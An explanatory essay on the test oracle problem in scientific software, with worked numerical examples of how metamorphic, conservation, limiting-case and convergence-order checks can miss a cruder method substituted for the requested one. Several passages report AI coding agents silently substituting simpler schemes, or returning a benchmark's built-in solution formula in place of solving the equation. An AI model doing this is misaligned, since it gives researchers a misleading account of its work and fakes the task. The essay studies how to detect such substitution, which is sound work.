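# The test oracle problem in scientific software: why wrong output can look right

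## What a test oracle is and why scientific programs often lack one

A test oracle is any means of checking whether a program's output is correct, such as a table of known values, a formula, an older program, or an expert's judgment. Much scientific software has no good one. For example, a hydrologist may want to know how a dissolved pollutant would spread along a river in the twelve hours after a spill. She asks for a program that solves the transport equation with the Crank–Nicolson method, a standard scheme that advances in small time steps and calculates each one from the average of the rates of change at its start and end. The program runs without an error message and draws a smooth hump of concentration that drifts downstream at about the speed of the river and flattens as it goes. She has nothing to compare this curve with, because the spill has not happened and no formula gives the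 answer for a real river's bends and bed.

Suppose whoever wrote the program, a colleague or an AI coding agent, used backward Euler instead, a simpler scheme that takes only the rate at the end of each step. The hump would still be smooth and drift downstream, but it would be somewhat lower and wider, by an amount that depends on the length of the time step. She couldn't tell this from the plot alone. The case is invented but plausible. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) begins with a similar one, in which an AI-written program for heat stress in a reactor part converges and draws smooth temperature fields but gets the stress wrong by a factor of three, because its time step is too long for its grid. (That error was hidden, though a step that is too long usually makes a calculation blow up visibly.) In *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether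 AI agents can reproduce published physics papers, agents often wrote code that only superficially implemented the algorithm it named.

### Howden's term and Weyuker's objection

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, traces the first use of the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a later text, quoted by the software tester Michael Bolton on his site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". It could consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal description of the design.

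Barr and colleagues define an oracle formally as a function *D* that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded. It returns true (acceptable) or false, and for some records it may return nothing. They compare it with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*). In general, no practical oracle is both. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the two kinds of failure a miss, when a tester passes a program that did something wrong, and a false alarm, when a tester fails a program that behaved properly. The hydrologist who glances at her curve will seldom raise a false alarm but will miss many errors.

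Howden assumed in his description that an oracle exists, but Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that an oracle is often unavailable in practice and may not exist at all. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if it has one in principle but using it would take an impractical amount of effort. She described three kinds of program that fit this definition.

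Some programs are written because nobody knows the correct answer. Yoo's lecture slides, *Non-testable Programs and Metamorphic Testing*, put most scientific computation in this category and give the digits of π as the example. In 1874 William Shanks reached 707 decimal places after fifteen years of calculation. Only the first 527 were right, and the error went unnoticed until 1946. The digits of π follow no visible pattern, so a wrong digit looks like a right one, and the only way to check Shanks's result was to repeat the calculation.

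Other programs produce more output than anyone can check. For example, a climate model can write out temperature, wind and humidity for every grid cell at every hour. An expert could probably judge any one of those numbers with enough effort, but nobody will judge them all.

In Weyuker's remaining kind, the tester misunderstands what the program should do and so checks its output against the wrong requirement. For example, when time steps are long, Crank–Nicolson can produce small ripples next to a sharp edge in the starting data, such as the edge of a fresh spill, while backward Euler damps them out. A hydrologist who asked for Crank–Nicolson but believes that a correct program always draws a smooth curve would reject the program that used it and accept one that used backward Euler instead.

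### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues sort the literature into four classes: 317 publications on specified oracles, 245 on derived ones, 76 on implicit ones, and 56 on what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge the output.

A specified oracle checks output against a formal statement of what the program must do. The survey includes assertions in this category, which are conditions that a programmer writes into the code and the computer checks during the run. Some work very well for numerical code. If a routine returns a solution *x* to a system of linear equations *Ax* = *b*, a tester can multiply *A* by *x* and see whether the result is *b*, without knowing the solution beforehand. But the check would still pass if someone had replaced the requested algorithm with a simpler one that also solves the system.

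A tester using a derived oracle checks a program's output against another source: documentation, an earlier version of the program, an independently written program (a pseudo-oracle), or a known relation between the outputs for two related inputs (a metamorphic relation). For example, a weather centre might rerun last year's release of its model after every code change and compare the forecasts. This assumes that last year's release was right. If that release already used a cruder method than intended, the comparison will not reveal the error.

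An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the subject, because it checks for events that are wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash or a memory error. In scientific code, a common example is the value "not a number", which appears when a calculation divides zero by zero. Method substitution, which means using a different and usually simpler method than the one requested without disclosing it, may cause none of these events. It may even prevent them, because the simpler method is often more robust. For example, backward Euler stays stable at step lengths that make many other schemes unstable.

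The remaining type is the human oracle, such as the hydrologist judging her plot. Most research on human oracles aims to reduce people's effort by giving them fewer test cases to judge or cases that are easier to understand. That helps less when the hydrologist has one clear plot but doesn't know what it should look like.

### Steps, errors and tolerances

Her difficulty comes partly from the way computers solve equations. The transport equation describes the concentration at every point of the river and at every instant, but a computer can hold only finitely many numbers. The programmer therefore replaces the continuous equation with arithmetic on finite steps of time and finite cells of space, which is called discretisation. The length of a step, usually written *h*, is the step size. Discretisation introduces an error, called the truncation error, even if every line of the code is right.

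A smaller problem shows how this error behaves. Leave out the river and keep only the chemical decay of the pollutant, with time measured so that the rate of loss equals the amount left: d*c*/d*t* = −*c*, starting from *c* = 1. This equation has an exact solution, *c* = e^(−*t*), so after one unit of time the right amount is 0.3679. Backward Euler sets the new amount equal to the old amount minus *h* times the new amount, which rearranges to

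*c*(new) = *c*(old) / (1 + *h*).

The averaging rule at the heart of Crank–Nicolson subtracts *h* times the mean of the old and new amounts, which gives

*c*(new) = *c*(old) × (1 − *h*/2) / (1 + *h*/2).

The two programs differ in one line. After one unit of time their errors, as a percentage of the right answer, are these:

| Number of steps | Step size *h* | Backward Euler | Averaging rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
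| 10 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.083% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.4% | 0.021% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 1.2% | 0.0052% |
| 80 | 0.0125 | 0.62% | 0.0013% |

Halving the step size roughly halves the error of backward Euler and quarters the error of the averaging rule. For a well-behaved method, the error is close to *C* × *h*^*p* once the step size *h* is small enough, where *C* depends on the problem and *p*, the order of accuracy, depends on the method. Backward Euler has order 1 and the averaging rule has order 2. To see a program's order, somebody has to run it at several step sizes and measure how fast the error shrinks, because a single answer isn't enough to determine it.

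Rounding also adds error. Most scientific programs keep about sixteen significant digits and drop the rest at every operation. The losses are tiny but they accumulate, and beyond some point smaller steps no longer improve accuracy.

So the output of a correct program will almost never equal a reference value exactly, and the tester has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference to accept. With a tolerance of 1%, backward Euler fails in the table at 10, 20 and 40 steps and passes at 80. With a tolerance of 5%, it passes at every step count. Whether the same program passes therefore depends on the number of steps and the tolerance, neither of which is part of the method.

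Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, found the same effect in programs written by AI agents for equations like the river's. All 16 programs for one family of flow problems used a first-order scheme, and they missed the tolerance on a coarse grid but met it on a finer one.

### Why scientific code in particular

*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviews 62 studies and lists the causes of missing oracles in scientific software. Thirty per cent of the studies reported oracle problems as an obstacle to testing. Kanewala and Bieman searched for studies in January 2013, so the causes they list predate AI-written code.

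The simplest reason, given by Weyuker, is that scientists write some programs to find unknown answers, so they have at best an approximate solution to compare the output with. Experiments cannot always provide the answer. Weapons laboratories, for example, use simulation to judge changes to nuclear weapons because they cannot test the weapons in the field. Other programs involve calculations so long, or outputs so complicated, that nobody can say what the right output would be. In exploratory work, the requirements are also unclear at the outset, so there is no specification from which to build an oracle.

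The model itself may be uncertain. Two hydrologists could defend different values for how strongly the river mixes, and each value gives a different hump, so the program has no single correct output. Whether an output is acceptable then depends on an expert's opinion.

Choosing a tolerance is hard for the reasons the table shows. A tolerance that is too tight makes correct programs fail because of rounding, while one that is too loose lets faulty programs pass. Kanewala and Bieman also note that rounding, truncation and simplifications in the model can hide faults. For example, a tester who expects a 2% error from the grid has no reason to investigate a 2% error caused by a bug.

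Some programs take so long to run that a large set of tests is impractical. Refinement tests are especially slow. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and halving the time step as well doubles the number of steps, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. Random simulations add to the problem because they need many runs. A program that models patients arriving at a hospital, for example, draws random numbers and gives a different result each time. No single run can pass or fail, so the tester has to repeat the simulation many times and judge the statistics.

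### Three questions inside "is it correct?"

As Bolton puts it on DevelopSense, output is correct only relative to some model, theory or principle. A scientific program's output could be correct relative to at least three things.

Validation means checking whether the model describes the real world correctly, and it needs measurements. An example is checking whether the transport equation, with this flow speed and this rate of mixing, describes what a pollutant in this river does. Verification means checking whether the program has solved that equation correctly, whether or not the equation is a good model, and it is mostly a matter of mathematics. Kanewala and Bieman note that different communities define these terms differently, and that scientists tend to regard the code and the model as inseparable and to test the code in order to assess the model. Because of this confusion, some scientists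 became convinced that they needed to change the physics in their model or invent a new algorithm, and later found small faults in the code.

The two kinds of error can also cancel. Backward Euler spreads the hump more than the equation's exact solution does. If the hydrologist has set the mixing rate too low, the extra spreading partly compensates, and the curve may fit a set of measurements fairly well even though both the model and the numerical solution are inaccurate.

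The remaining question is whether the program used the method the researcher requested. People often leave this out of their definition of correctness. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), an account of a physicist supervising an AI coding agent, defines correctness in scientific software as agreement with physical law, as opposed to code that compiles and passes its tests. That standard is sensible for the model and the solution, but it doesn't show whether the program used the requested method, because sound backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson programs both keep the total mass of pollutant constant.

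A program can also match a reference solution and still be wrong. Linghu and Wang stress that agreement shows only that the output is close to the reference. They describe an earlier study in which a program was supposed to compute the deformation of a solid under plane stress, the usual assumption for thin plates, but used plane strain, which suits long bodies such as dams. On a plot, the result was indistinguishable from the reference. The researchers found the change, which was to the equations rather than the numerical scheme, only by comparing the program's code with the reference code.

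Linghu and Wang's own experiments include a purer case, in which some AI-written programs produced accurate answers without solving any equation. Benchmark designers often choose a solution first and derive the problem from it, so that they have an exact answer to compare against. This can make it possible to recover the solution's formula from the problem's data, and these programs did so and returned the formula's values. Their output matched the reference to within rounding error, many orders of magnitude closer than any real solver's. A tester who checked only accuracy would have ranked these programs first.

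The method can matter even when the answer is accurate enough. Researchers ask for a particular method because of how it behaves across many problems and step sizes, and one accurate answer is weak evidence of that. A formula recovered from one river's data is useless for the next river, whose data has no solution built into it. Backward Euler with very short steps may work well for a twelve-hour forecast but take too long to run for a year-long one. The hydrologist will also name Crank–Nicolson in her paper, so a reader who repeats the calculation with half the time step will expect the error to fall by a factor of four.

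## What can and cannot be decided without a known answer

A tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Michael Bolton, who credits Weyuker with the point, gives the example on DevelopSense of a program that returns 4.2 as the cosine of 72. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so 4.2 must be wrong. But the same check would accept every number in that range, and all but one of them are wrong.

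For a given input, the outputs a check accepts are its accepted set. For the cosine check, this is the interval from −1 to 1. For a comparison with a reference value at a tolerance of 1%, it is a narrow band around that value. When a tester applies several checks, a substituted method goes undetected if its output lies in all of their accepted sets. A tester judging a check needs to know which outputs it accepts besides the right one, and whether a likely substitute would produce one of those.

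The cosine check is a partial oracle, meaning it can reject some wrong outputs but cannot confirm a right one. Howden, in *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles* (2008), calls such a check a "necessity oracle" because it tests for a property that correct output must have. It returns either "invalid" or "unknown". For example, when a program merges two sorted files, the merged file must be as long as the two originals together. A tester can reject a file of the wrong length, but a file of the right length may still hold the wrong records. Howden also describes the reverse, a sufficiency oracle, which returns either "valid" or "unknown". If one of the two files is empty, for instance, the output is right when it equals the other file. Scientists who have an exact formula for one special case are in a similar position, because they can confirm the program's answer only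 in that case.

Partial oracles work well when a fault affects the property they check. Howden describes a program meant to total the financial transactions in each account. When an account's last record was not a financial one, the program failed to close the subtotal and carried it over to the next account. A tester who knew only how many accounts had financial records could find the fault by counting the totals in the output, because some were missing. Howden concluded that in cases like this a necessity oracle, such as this count, is simpler, cheaper and more effective than a second version of the program.

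Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give a formal framework for such comparisons. They treat an oracle *o* as a set of pairs of a test *t* and a program *p*, where *o(t, p)* means that the program passes the test. They write corr(*t, p, s*) when the program's behaviour on that test satisfies the specification *s*, meaning the true requirements, whether or not anyone has written them down properly. As in Barr and colleagues' definitions, an oracle is sound if *o* ⇒ corr and complete if corr ⇒ *o*. An oracle with both properties is perfect. Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since an oracle that passes every program on every test is complete.

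Staats and his co-authors call one complete oracle at least as powerful as another if the second accepts every test that the first accepts. Adding an assertion therefore can never make a complete oracle less powerful, but the new assertion adds no power if every output that satisfies the old ones also satisfies it.

### Which outputs each check accepts

A sine routine is a convenient example, because we know the right answers and can see which wrong ones get through. Suppose a researcher asks for a routine that sums the power series *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − … until further terms no longer change the sixteenth digit. Whoever writes it uses a shortcut instead, a formula that the Indian mathematician Bhaskara I gave in the seventh century for angles between 0 and π:

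sin *x* ≈ 16*x*(π − *x*) / (5π² − 4*x*(π − *x*)).

At *x* = 1 the formula gives 0.8402, and the correct value is 0.8415. Its largest error between 0 and π is about 0.0016, which is too small to see on an ordinary plot. The table shows the formula's results on eight checks, all of which the full power series would pass.

| Check | Tolerance | Bhaskara's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The curve is a smooth arch between 0 and 1 | by eye | passes |
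| sin 0 = 0, sin(π/6) = 1/2, sin(π/2) = 1 | rounding error | passes |
| sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* | rounding error | passes |
| sin *x* / *x* is close to 1 when *x* is tiny | 1% | fails (1.9% off) |
| sin²*x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, at *x* = 1 | 1% | passes (0.24% off) |
| The same relation | 0.1% | fails |
| Agreement with a second program that sums the series, at *x* = 1 | 1% | passes (0.15% off) |
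| The same comparison at *x* = 0.1 | 1% | fails (1.3% off) |

The first row is a plausibility check, which tests only whether output has the expected shape, sign, size or smoothness. It rejects values like 4.2, sudden jumps and curves that point the wrong way. It accepts almost any competent approximation, because people design approximations to have the right general shape. The hydrologist makes this kind of check when she glances at her plot. If she has seen many spills, she will have some idea of how wide the hump should be and will accept fewer curves, but she will probably still accept one that is a few per cent too wide.

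A conservation law is a stricter requirement on one feature of the output. If nothing breaks the pollutant down, the total amount in the river must stay the same. This rules out a program that loses some of it, perhaps through a mistake at the end of the modelled stretch. But if the output is a list of 1,000 concentrations, the law constrains only their sum, so 999 of them can have any values as long as the last one makes the total right. A hump that is too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place can therefore satisfy the law exactly.

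Testers can also use a limiting case, simplifying the input until they know the answer. The sine of a very small angle is almost equal to the angle, so their ratio should be close to 1. For Bhaskara's formula, the ratio approaches 16/(5π), or about 1.019, so a test with a 1% tolerance detects the error. This works because the formula's percentage error is largest near zero. The values testers are most likely to know are much less useful, because the formula is exact at 0, π/6 and π/2. For the river, a good limiting case is zero mixing. The true hump then travels without changing shape, so any widening comes from the numerical method.

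If no formula is available, the tester can use a second program as a pseudo-oracle and accept any result within a set tolerance of its output. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, describe two ways this can miss errors. In a correlated failure, both programs are wrong in the same way. In coincidental correctness, something goes wrong inside the program being tested, but its output is still one that a correct version could have produced. To reduce correlated failures, they recommend using independent teams and different algorithms, programming languages and platforms. However, independent teams still make some of the same mistakes.

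Comparing programs that use different algorithms helps to check an answer but not a method. If the second program computes the sine in a third way, agreement suggests that both answers are about right but doesn't show which method either program used. Disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. Testers sometimes take a majority vote among several programs, but Patel and Hierons note that the vote can reject a correct one. For example, if two out of three programs used Bhaskara's formula, a strict enough vote would reject the power series.

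Testing with a metamorphic relation doesn't require a second program. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, introduce the idea with the sine of 12. Suppose a program returns −0.5365. Few people know whether that is right, but sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*, so the program should return the same number for π − 12, which is about −8.8584. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a transformation of the input, here from *x* to π − *x*, paired with a relation that must then hold between the two outputs, here equality. A tester can generate thousands of random inputs and apply the relation to all of them automatically.

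The relation sin *x* = sin(π − *x*) accepts any two equal outputs, however wrong they are. Bhaskara's formula always satisfies it, because the formula uses *x* only in the product *x*(π − *x*), which doesn't change when π − *x* replaces *x*. The formula returns 0.8402 for both 1 and π − 1. A program that uses the requested power series but stops after three terms returns 0.8417 for 1, which is closer to the true value than Bhaskara's result, but 0.8800 for π − 1. The relation therefore rejects a crude version of the requested method and accepts a different method.

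Segura and colleagues use "tightness" to mean how hard a relation is to satisfy by chance. An equality like sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* is much tighter than a relation that only requires two outputs to differ. But Bhaskara's formula satisfies the equality because it has the same symmetry as the sine, not by chance, so a tighter relation of the same kind wouldn't help. The test needs a relation that checks something other than the symmetry, such as sin²*x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, which exposes the formula if the tolerance is small enough.

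This is one reason Segura and colleagues advise testers to use a variety of relations. *GenMorph* (2023), which describes a tool that generates relations automatically, likewise recommends using several with different input transformations, because they may detect different faults. However, relations that look different can be equivalent. For example, sin(π/2 + *x*) = sin(π/2 − *x*) is the earlier sine relation with the angle measured from a different starting point, so it accepts exactly the same programs.

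### Checking the output and checking the method

A check that rejects every wrong answer may still not show whether the method is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, the original report on the technique, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) consider a routine that solves systems of linear equations by Gaussian elimination. This method subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove the unknowns one at a time. Before removing each unknown, a careful version finds the equation with the largest coefficient for it and moves that equation into place. Their routine has a fault in this step, which is called pivoting.

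For one system of three equations, the faulty routine returns (0, 0, 1/3), and substituting this into the equations confirms that it is correct. Exchanging two of the equations cannot change the solution, but after such an exchange the routine reports that no solution exists, because it moves the wrong equation into place and finds a zero where it needs a number to divide by. Substitution correctly confirmed the original answer but did not reveal the fault in the routine.

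Now suppose that the researcher asks for elimination with pivoting and gets a routine that never exchanges equations. Elimination without exchanges is a legitimate method, and it is safe for many systems, such as those in which one coefficient in each equation, the one on the diagonal, outweighs all the others in that equation together. On the system

*x* + 3*y* = 4
2*x* + *y* = 3

both methods return *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. On the system

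10⁻²⁰*x* + *y* = 1
*x* + *y* = 2

the solution is again 1 and 1, to about twenty digits, and elimination with pivoting finds it. The routine without exchanges multiplies the first equation by 10²⁰ and subtracts it from the second, which leaves

(1 − 10²⁰)*y* = 2 − 10²⁰.

A computer that keeps sixteen digits rounds both 1 − 10²⁰ and 2 − 10²⁰ to −10²⁰, so it gets *y* = 1. The first equation then becomes 10⁻²⁰*x* = 1 − 1 = 0, and the routine returns *x* = 0 without warning. Substituting these values into the second equation would show the error, since 0 + 1 is not 2. But a tester who had tried only easy systems would have seen the two methods agree.

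In the framework of Staats et al., a specification may include requirements on what happens inside the program, such as "solve the equations accurately, using elimination with pivoting". Suppose one program does this, another leaves out the pivoting, and both print the same output for an easy system of equations. An oracle that considers only the output must give both programs the same verdict. If it passes both, it is not sound, because one program violates the specification, and if it fails both, it is not complete, because the other satisfies it. No such oracle can therefore be perfect for this specification on this test, although the same oracle may well be perfect for the looser specification "solve the equations accurately".

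The tester can respond by choosing harder inputs or by looking at more than the output. Staats and colleagues compare the two options with a small looping program that should print the input from the previous round, but by mistake stores double the input. Its first output is always 0, which is correct, so a tester who runs only one round and checks only the output will never find the fault. If the tester runs one round for each of the 100 possible inputs and also checks the stored value, the fault is certain to show. If the program runs for two rounds, the output alone reveals the fault for 99 of the 100 possible first inputs, all except 0, which doubling doesn't change.

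Looking beyond the output often gives more direct evidence of a substituted method. The elimination routine could record every exchange of equations. On the easy system above, the method with pivoting makes one exchange, because 2 is larger than 1, and the substitute makes none, so the record distinguishes two programs whose outputs are identical. Someone can also read the code, although a function's name is poor evidence of what it does. Patel and Hierons describe a proposal to compare execution traces (records of which parts of a program ran) instead of outputs. They add that there is little evidence that this works except for comparing successive versions of the same program.

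Barr and colleagues count running time and power consumption among the things a tester can observe. Running time is informative when the methods need very different amounts of computation. It would hardly help detect the missing pivoting, because the search for the largest coefficient is a small part of the computation.

Tests on the output can also help show which method a program used, if they check a property that the requested method has and likely substitutes lack. Most metamorphic relations don't help with this because they describe the function or equation being computed, such as the sine, so every sound method satisfies them. The order of accuracy does help because it is a property of the method, but it can only rule out some methods, since many have the same order.

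If the output is correct, the method sometimes doesn't matter. Somebody who needs the solution of one system of equations can substitute the answer back and, unless the system is unusually sensitive to small changes, accept it whichever method produced it. The method also doesn't matter for a program that will only ever receive easy inputs. If a laboratory solves only systems for which elimination needs no pivoting, leaving it out does no harm and saves a little time. A researcher may also have named a method merely out of habit.

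But the reply works only if the tester already knows that the output is correct, and the hydrologist does not. She believes the curve because a method with known behaviour produced it. Mathematicians have studied how large the errors of Crank–Nicolson can be and when it produces ripples, but she can use those results only if the program uses that method. Without a reference solution, the method is a large part of her evidence for the answer, and she loses that evidence if somebody has replaced the method without saying so, even if the curve happens to be right.

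### What a believable plot is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a check should change one's confidence that a program uses the requested method. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 10% of programs use a substitute. The plot looks right for 95% of the programs that use the requested method, since some of those have other bugs, and for 80% of those that use a substitute. The probability that a program with a good-looking plot uses a substitute is then

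(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086.

At these rates, 100 out of 1,000 programs use a substitute, and 80 of those produce a good plot. The other 900 use the requested method, and 855 of those produce a good plot. Substitutes therefore account for 80 of the 935 good plots, so seeing a good plot lowers the probability of a substitute from 10% to 8.6%.

A second check, such as a comparison on a hard input or a record of the exchanges in an elimination routine, might pass only 5% of substitutes and again 95% of the programs with the requested method. Of the 860 programs that pass, 5 are substitutes, or about 0.6%. Both checks pass the requested method equally often, so a tester who runs them only on correct programs can't learn that they differ in how often they pass a substitute.

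A bad-looking plot is stronger evidence than a good one, though far from proof. In this example, 20 substitutes and 45 programs with the requested method produce bad plots, so a bad plot raises the probability of a substitute from 10% to 31%. The other 69% of programs with bad plots use the requested method but have something else wrong with them.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If half of all programs used a substitute, a good plot would lower the probability only to about 46%, and the stricter check would lower it to 5%. Barr and colleagues' definitions include a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. A calculation like this can produce such a number, but its accuracy depends on the estimates used.

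Adding more checks of the same kind may do little to make up for a weak one. Suppose the hydrologist checks that the curve is smooth, is nowhere negative and has a single hump. If the checks were independent, and substitutes passed each one 80% of the time and the requested method 95% of the time, about 51% of substitutes would pass all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The probability that a curve passing all three came from a substitute would then be 6.2%, down from 8.6% with one check. But the checks are not independent. A substitute that draws a smooth curve is usually a sound method in its own right, so its curve will probably also be positive and have one hump. If every program that passes the smoothness check also passes the other two, 80% of substitutes pass all three and the probability stays at 8.6%.

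The pass rate to multiply by is therefore the one among substitutes that passed the earlier checks. If a check accepts every wrong output that the earlier checks accepted, this rate is 100% and the check adds nothing. A mass balance may add little to the three checks on the hydrologist's plot, because most established schemes conserve mass. Rerunning the program with the mixing set to zero would probably add more, because schemes that produce equally believable humps can differ widely on that input. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* relates the choice of metamorphic relations to set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here the items are faults, and each set contains the faults that one relation can expose.

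Ten independent weak checks, each with the same pass rates as the plot, would lower the probability of a substitute to about 2%. But they would also reject 40% of the programs that use the requested method, and somebody would have to investigate those false alarms.

Testers seldom know the pass rate for substitutes, but they can estimate it. The hydrologist could ask for a backward Euler version and see whether her checks reject it. This is a form of mutation testing, the practice of deliberately inserting faults into a program to see whether its checks detect them. Staats and colleagues define success for the tests and the oracle together, requiring that the oracle report a fault on at least one test for every altered program. The usual alterations are small, such as changing an arithmetic operator or swapping two variable names, so a tester worried about substituted methods has to write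 those versions separately.

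## Two worked examples of a cruder method with believable output

Two small problems show what happens when a tester runs her checks on a substitute program. Both have exact solutions, so anyone can measure the errors, and a reader can repeat the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. In each, the substitute is a standard textbook method that people often use on purpose. (The section on AI agents describes a real case, in which an agent replaced the method in a nuclear-structure calculation.)

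### Logistic growth with Euler's method

The logistic equation describes growth that slows as it nears a limit, such as yeast filling a flask. If *y* is the population as a fraction of that limit, and the unit of time is chosen so that the early growth rate is 1, the equation is *y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*), where *y*′ is the rate of change of *y*. Starting from *y* = 0.1, the exact solution is *y* = 1/(1 + 9e^(−*t*)).

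Suppose a biologist doesn't know this formula. She asks for a program that uses the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a step of 0.5, and she gets one that uses Euler's method with the same step.

Euler's method calculates the slope at the start of a step and follows it in a straight line to the end. At *y* = 0.1 the slope is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so after the first step *y* is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.145. This is too low because the slope increases during the step. Runge–Kutta calculates four slopes: one at the start (0.0900), two successive estimates at the middle (0.1075 and 0.1108), and one at the end (0.1312). Their average, with the two middle slopes counted double, is 0.1096, so *y* is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1096 = 0.1548. This matches the exact value to four decimal places.

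| *t* | Exact | Runge–Kutta | Euler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1548 | 0.1548 | 0.1450 |
| 1.0 | 0.2320 | 0.2319 | 0.2070 |
| 1.5 | 0.3324 | 0.3324 | 0.2891 |
| 2.0 | 0.4509 | 0.4508 | 0.3918 |

At *t* = 2, Euler's value is 13% too low. The curve reaches one half at about *t* = 2.45 instead of 2.20. It catches up with the exact curve near *t* = 4.5, runs slightly above it, and then levels off at 1 as it should. The biologist has no reason to reject it by eye, because it rises throughout, stays between 0 and 1, and has the S shape that textbooks show for logistic growth.

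She could also check a metamorphic relation, that a run from time 0 to time 2 gives the same result as a run from 0 to 1 followed by a new run from there to 2. She stops at *t* = 1 with 0.2070, starts a new run from that number, and gets 0.3918 again, identical to the last digit. The results must match because Euler's method calculates each step from the current value of *y* alone, so the restarted run repeats the same arithmetic. Runge–Kutta passes for the same reason.

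A stricter test is whether the curve obeys the equation. At *t* = 1 Euler's curve has *y* = 0.20699, so its slope should be 0.20699 × 0.79301 = 0.1641. If she estimates the slope from that point and the next one, she also gets (0.28906 − 0.20699)/0.5 = 0.1641, but only because this estimate is Euler's formula rearranged. The same test on the Runge–Kutta output gives 0.2009 where the equation requires 0.1781, so the method she asked for fails the test and the substitute passes.

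If she estimates the slope from the points on either side of *t* = 1, the results reverse. Euler's slope is 0.1441, which is 12% below the required 0.1641, while Runge–Kutta's is within 0.3%. Such a check therefore has to estimate slopes more accurately than the suspected substitute does. *Programming with Chebfun* (2026) describes a refined version of this check for the Richards equation, which governs how water moves through soil. It uses software that represents functions as polynomials to convert a conventional program's output into a continuous function, then puts that function back into the equation. The amount by which the function fails to satisfy the equation, called the residual, shows how accurate the program is without an exact solution.

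She can also run the program backwards. Starting from the value at *t* = 2 and taking four steps of −0.5 should lead back to 0.1. Runge–Kutta returns 0.10001. Euler's method returns 0.056, because it uses slopes that are too small on the way up and too large on the way down, and both errors lower the result. This check detects the substitution and needs no known answer beyond the starting value. However, it wouldn't detect every substitute. The averaging rule behind Crank–Nicolson treats the two ends of a step alike, so its backward steps undo its forward steps and it returns exactly 0.1, even though it is only a second-order method.

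### Estimating the order by halving the step

The most informative test is to halve the step and see how much the error shrinks. With a step of 0.25, Euler's method gives 0.4202 at *t* = 2, and with 0.125 it gives 0.4353.

| Euler's step size | Value at *t* = 2 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3918 | 0.0590 |
| 0.25 | 0.4202 | 0.0306 |
| 0.125 | 0.4353 | 0.0155 |

The error falls by a factor of 1.93 and then 1.97, close to the factor of 2 expected from a first-order method. A fourth-order method would give about 16.

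The errors in the table come from the exact solution, which the biologist doesn't have. She can do without it if she has results at three step sizes. If the result at step *h* is roughly the true answer plus *C* × *h*^*p*, where *p* is the order, subtracting one result from another removes the true answer. The difference between the first and second results is then 2^*p* times the difference between the second and third. For Euler's method,

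(0.4202 − 0.3918) / (0.4353 − 0.4202) = 0.0284 / 0.0151 ≈ 1.88,

and the power of 2 that gives 1.88 is 0.91. One more halving brings the estimate to 0.97. Runge–Kutta at steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 gives an estimate of 3.7. Neither number is a whole one, but nobody would mistake 0.91 for 4.

The same three results also give a better estimate than any of them alone. If the method is first-order, the error left at the smallest step is about as large as the last change, so the biologist can add that change once more to get 0.4353 + 0.0151 = 0.4504. The exact value is 0.4509. With this correction, called Richardson extrapolation, she could tell without knowing the exact solution that her original 0.3918 was about 13% too low.

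Engineers use this procedure on much larger calculations. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the group behind the WIND flow simulation code, works through the airflow into a supersonic inlet. The computed pressure recovery was 0.96178 on the coarsest of three grids, 0.96854 on the middle one and 0.97050 on the finest. The estimated order is 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2. The tutorial attributes the gap to causes such as a stretched grid, shocks and the turbulence model, and adds that boundary conditions and grid quality usually reduce the observed order below the theoretical one.

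This makes it hard to use the test to identify a method. The formula holds only when the steps are small enough for the leading error term to dominate, which numerical analysts call the asymptotic range. *A biomolecular electrostatics solver using Python, GPUs and boundary elements* (2013) gives the usual check, which is to estimate the order from three resolutions and see whether it matches the order expected of the method. That check assumes the method is known, so it doesn't suit the biologist, who wants to assume the grids are adequate and test the method. A single estimate of 1.3 from a supposedly second-order program could mean a coarse grid, a first-order scheme, or a fault at the boundary.

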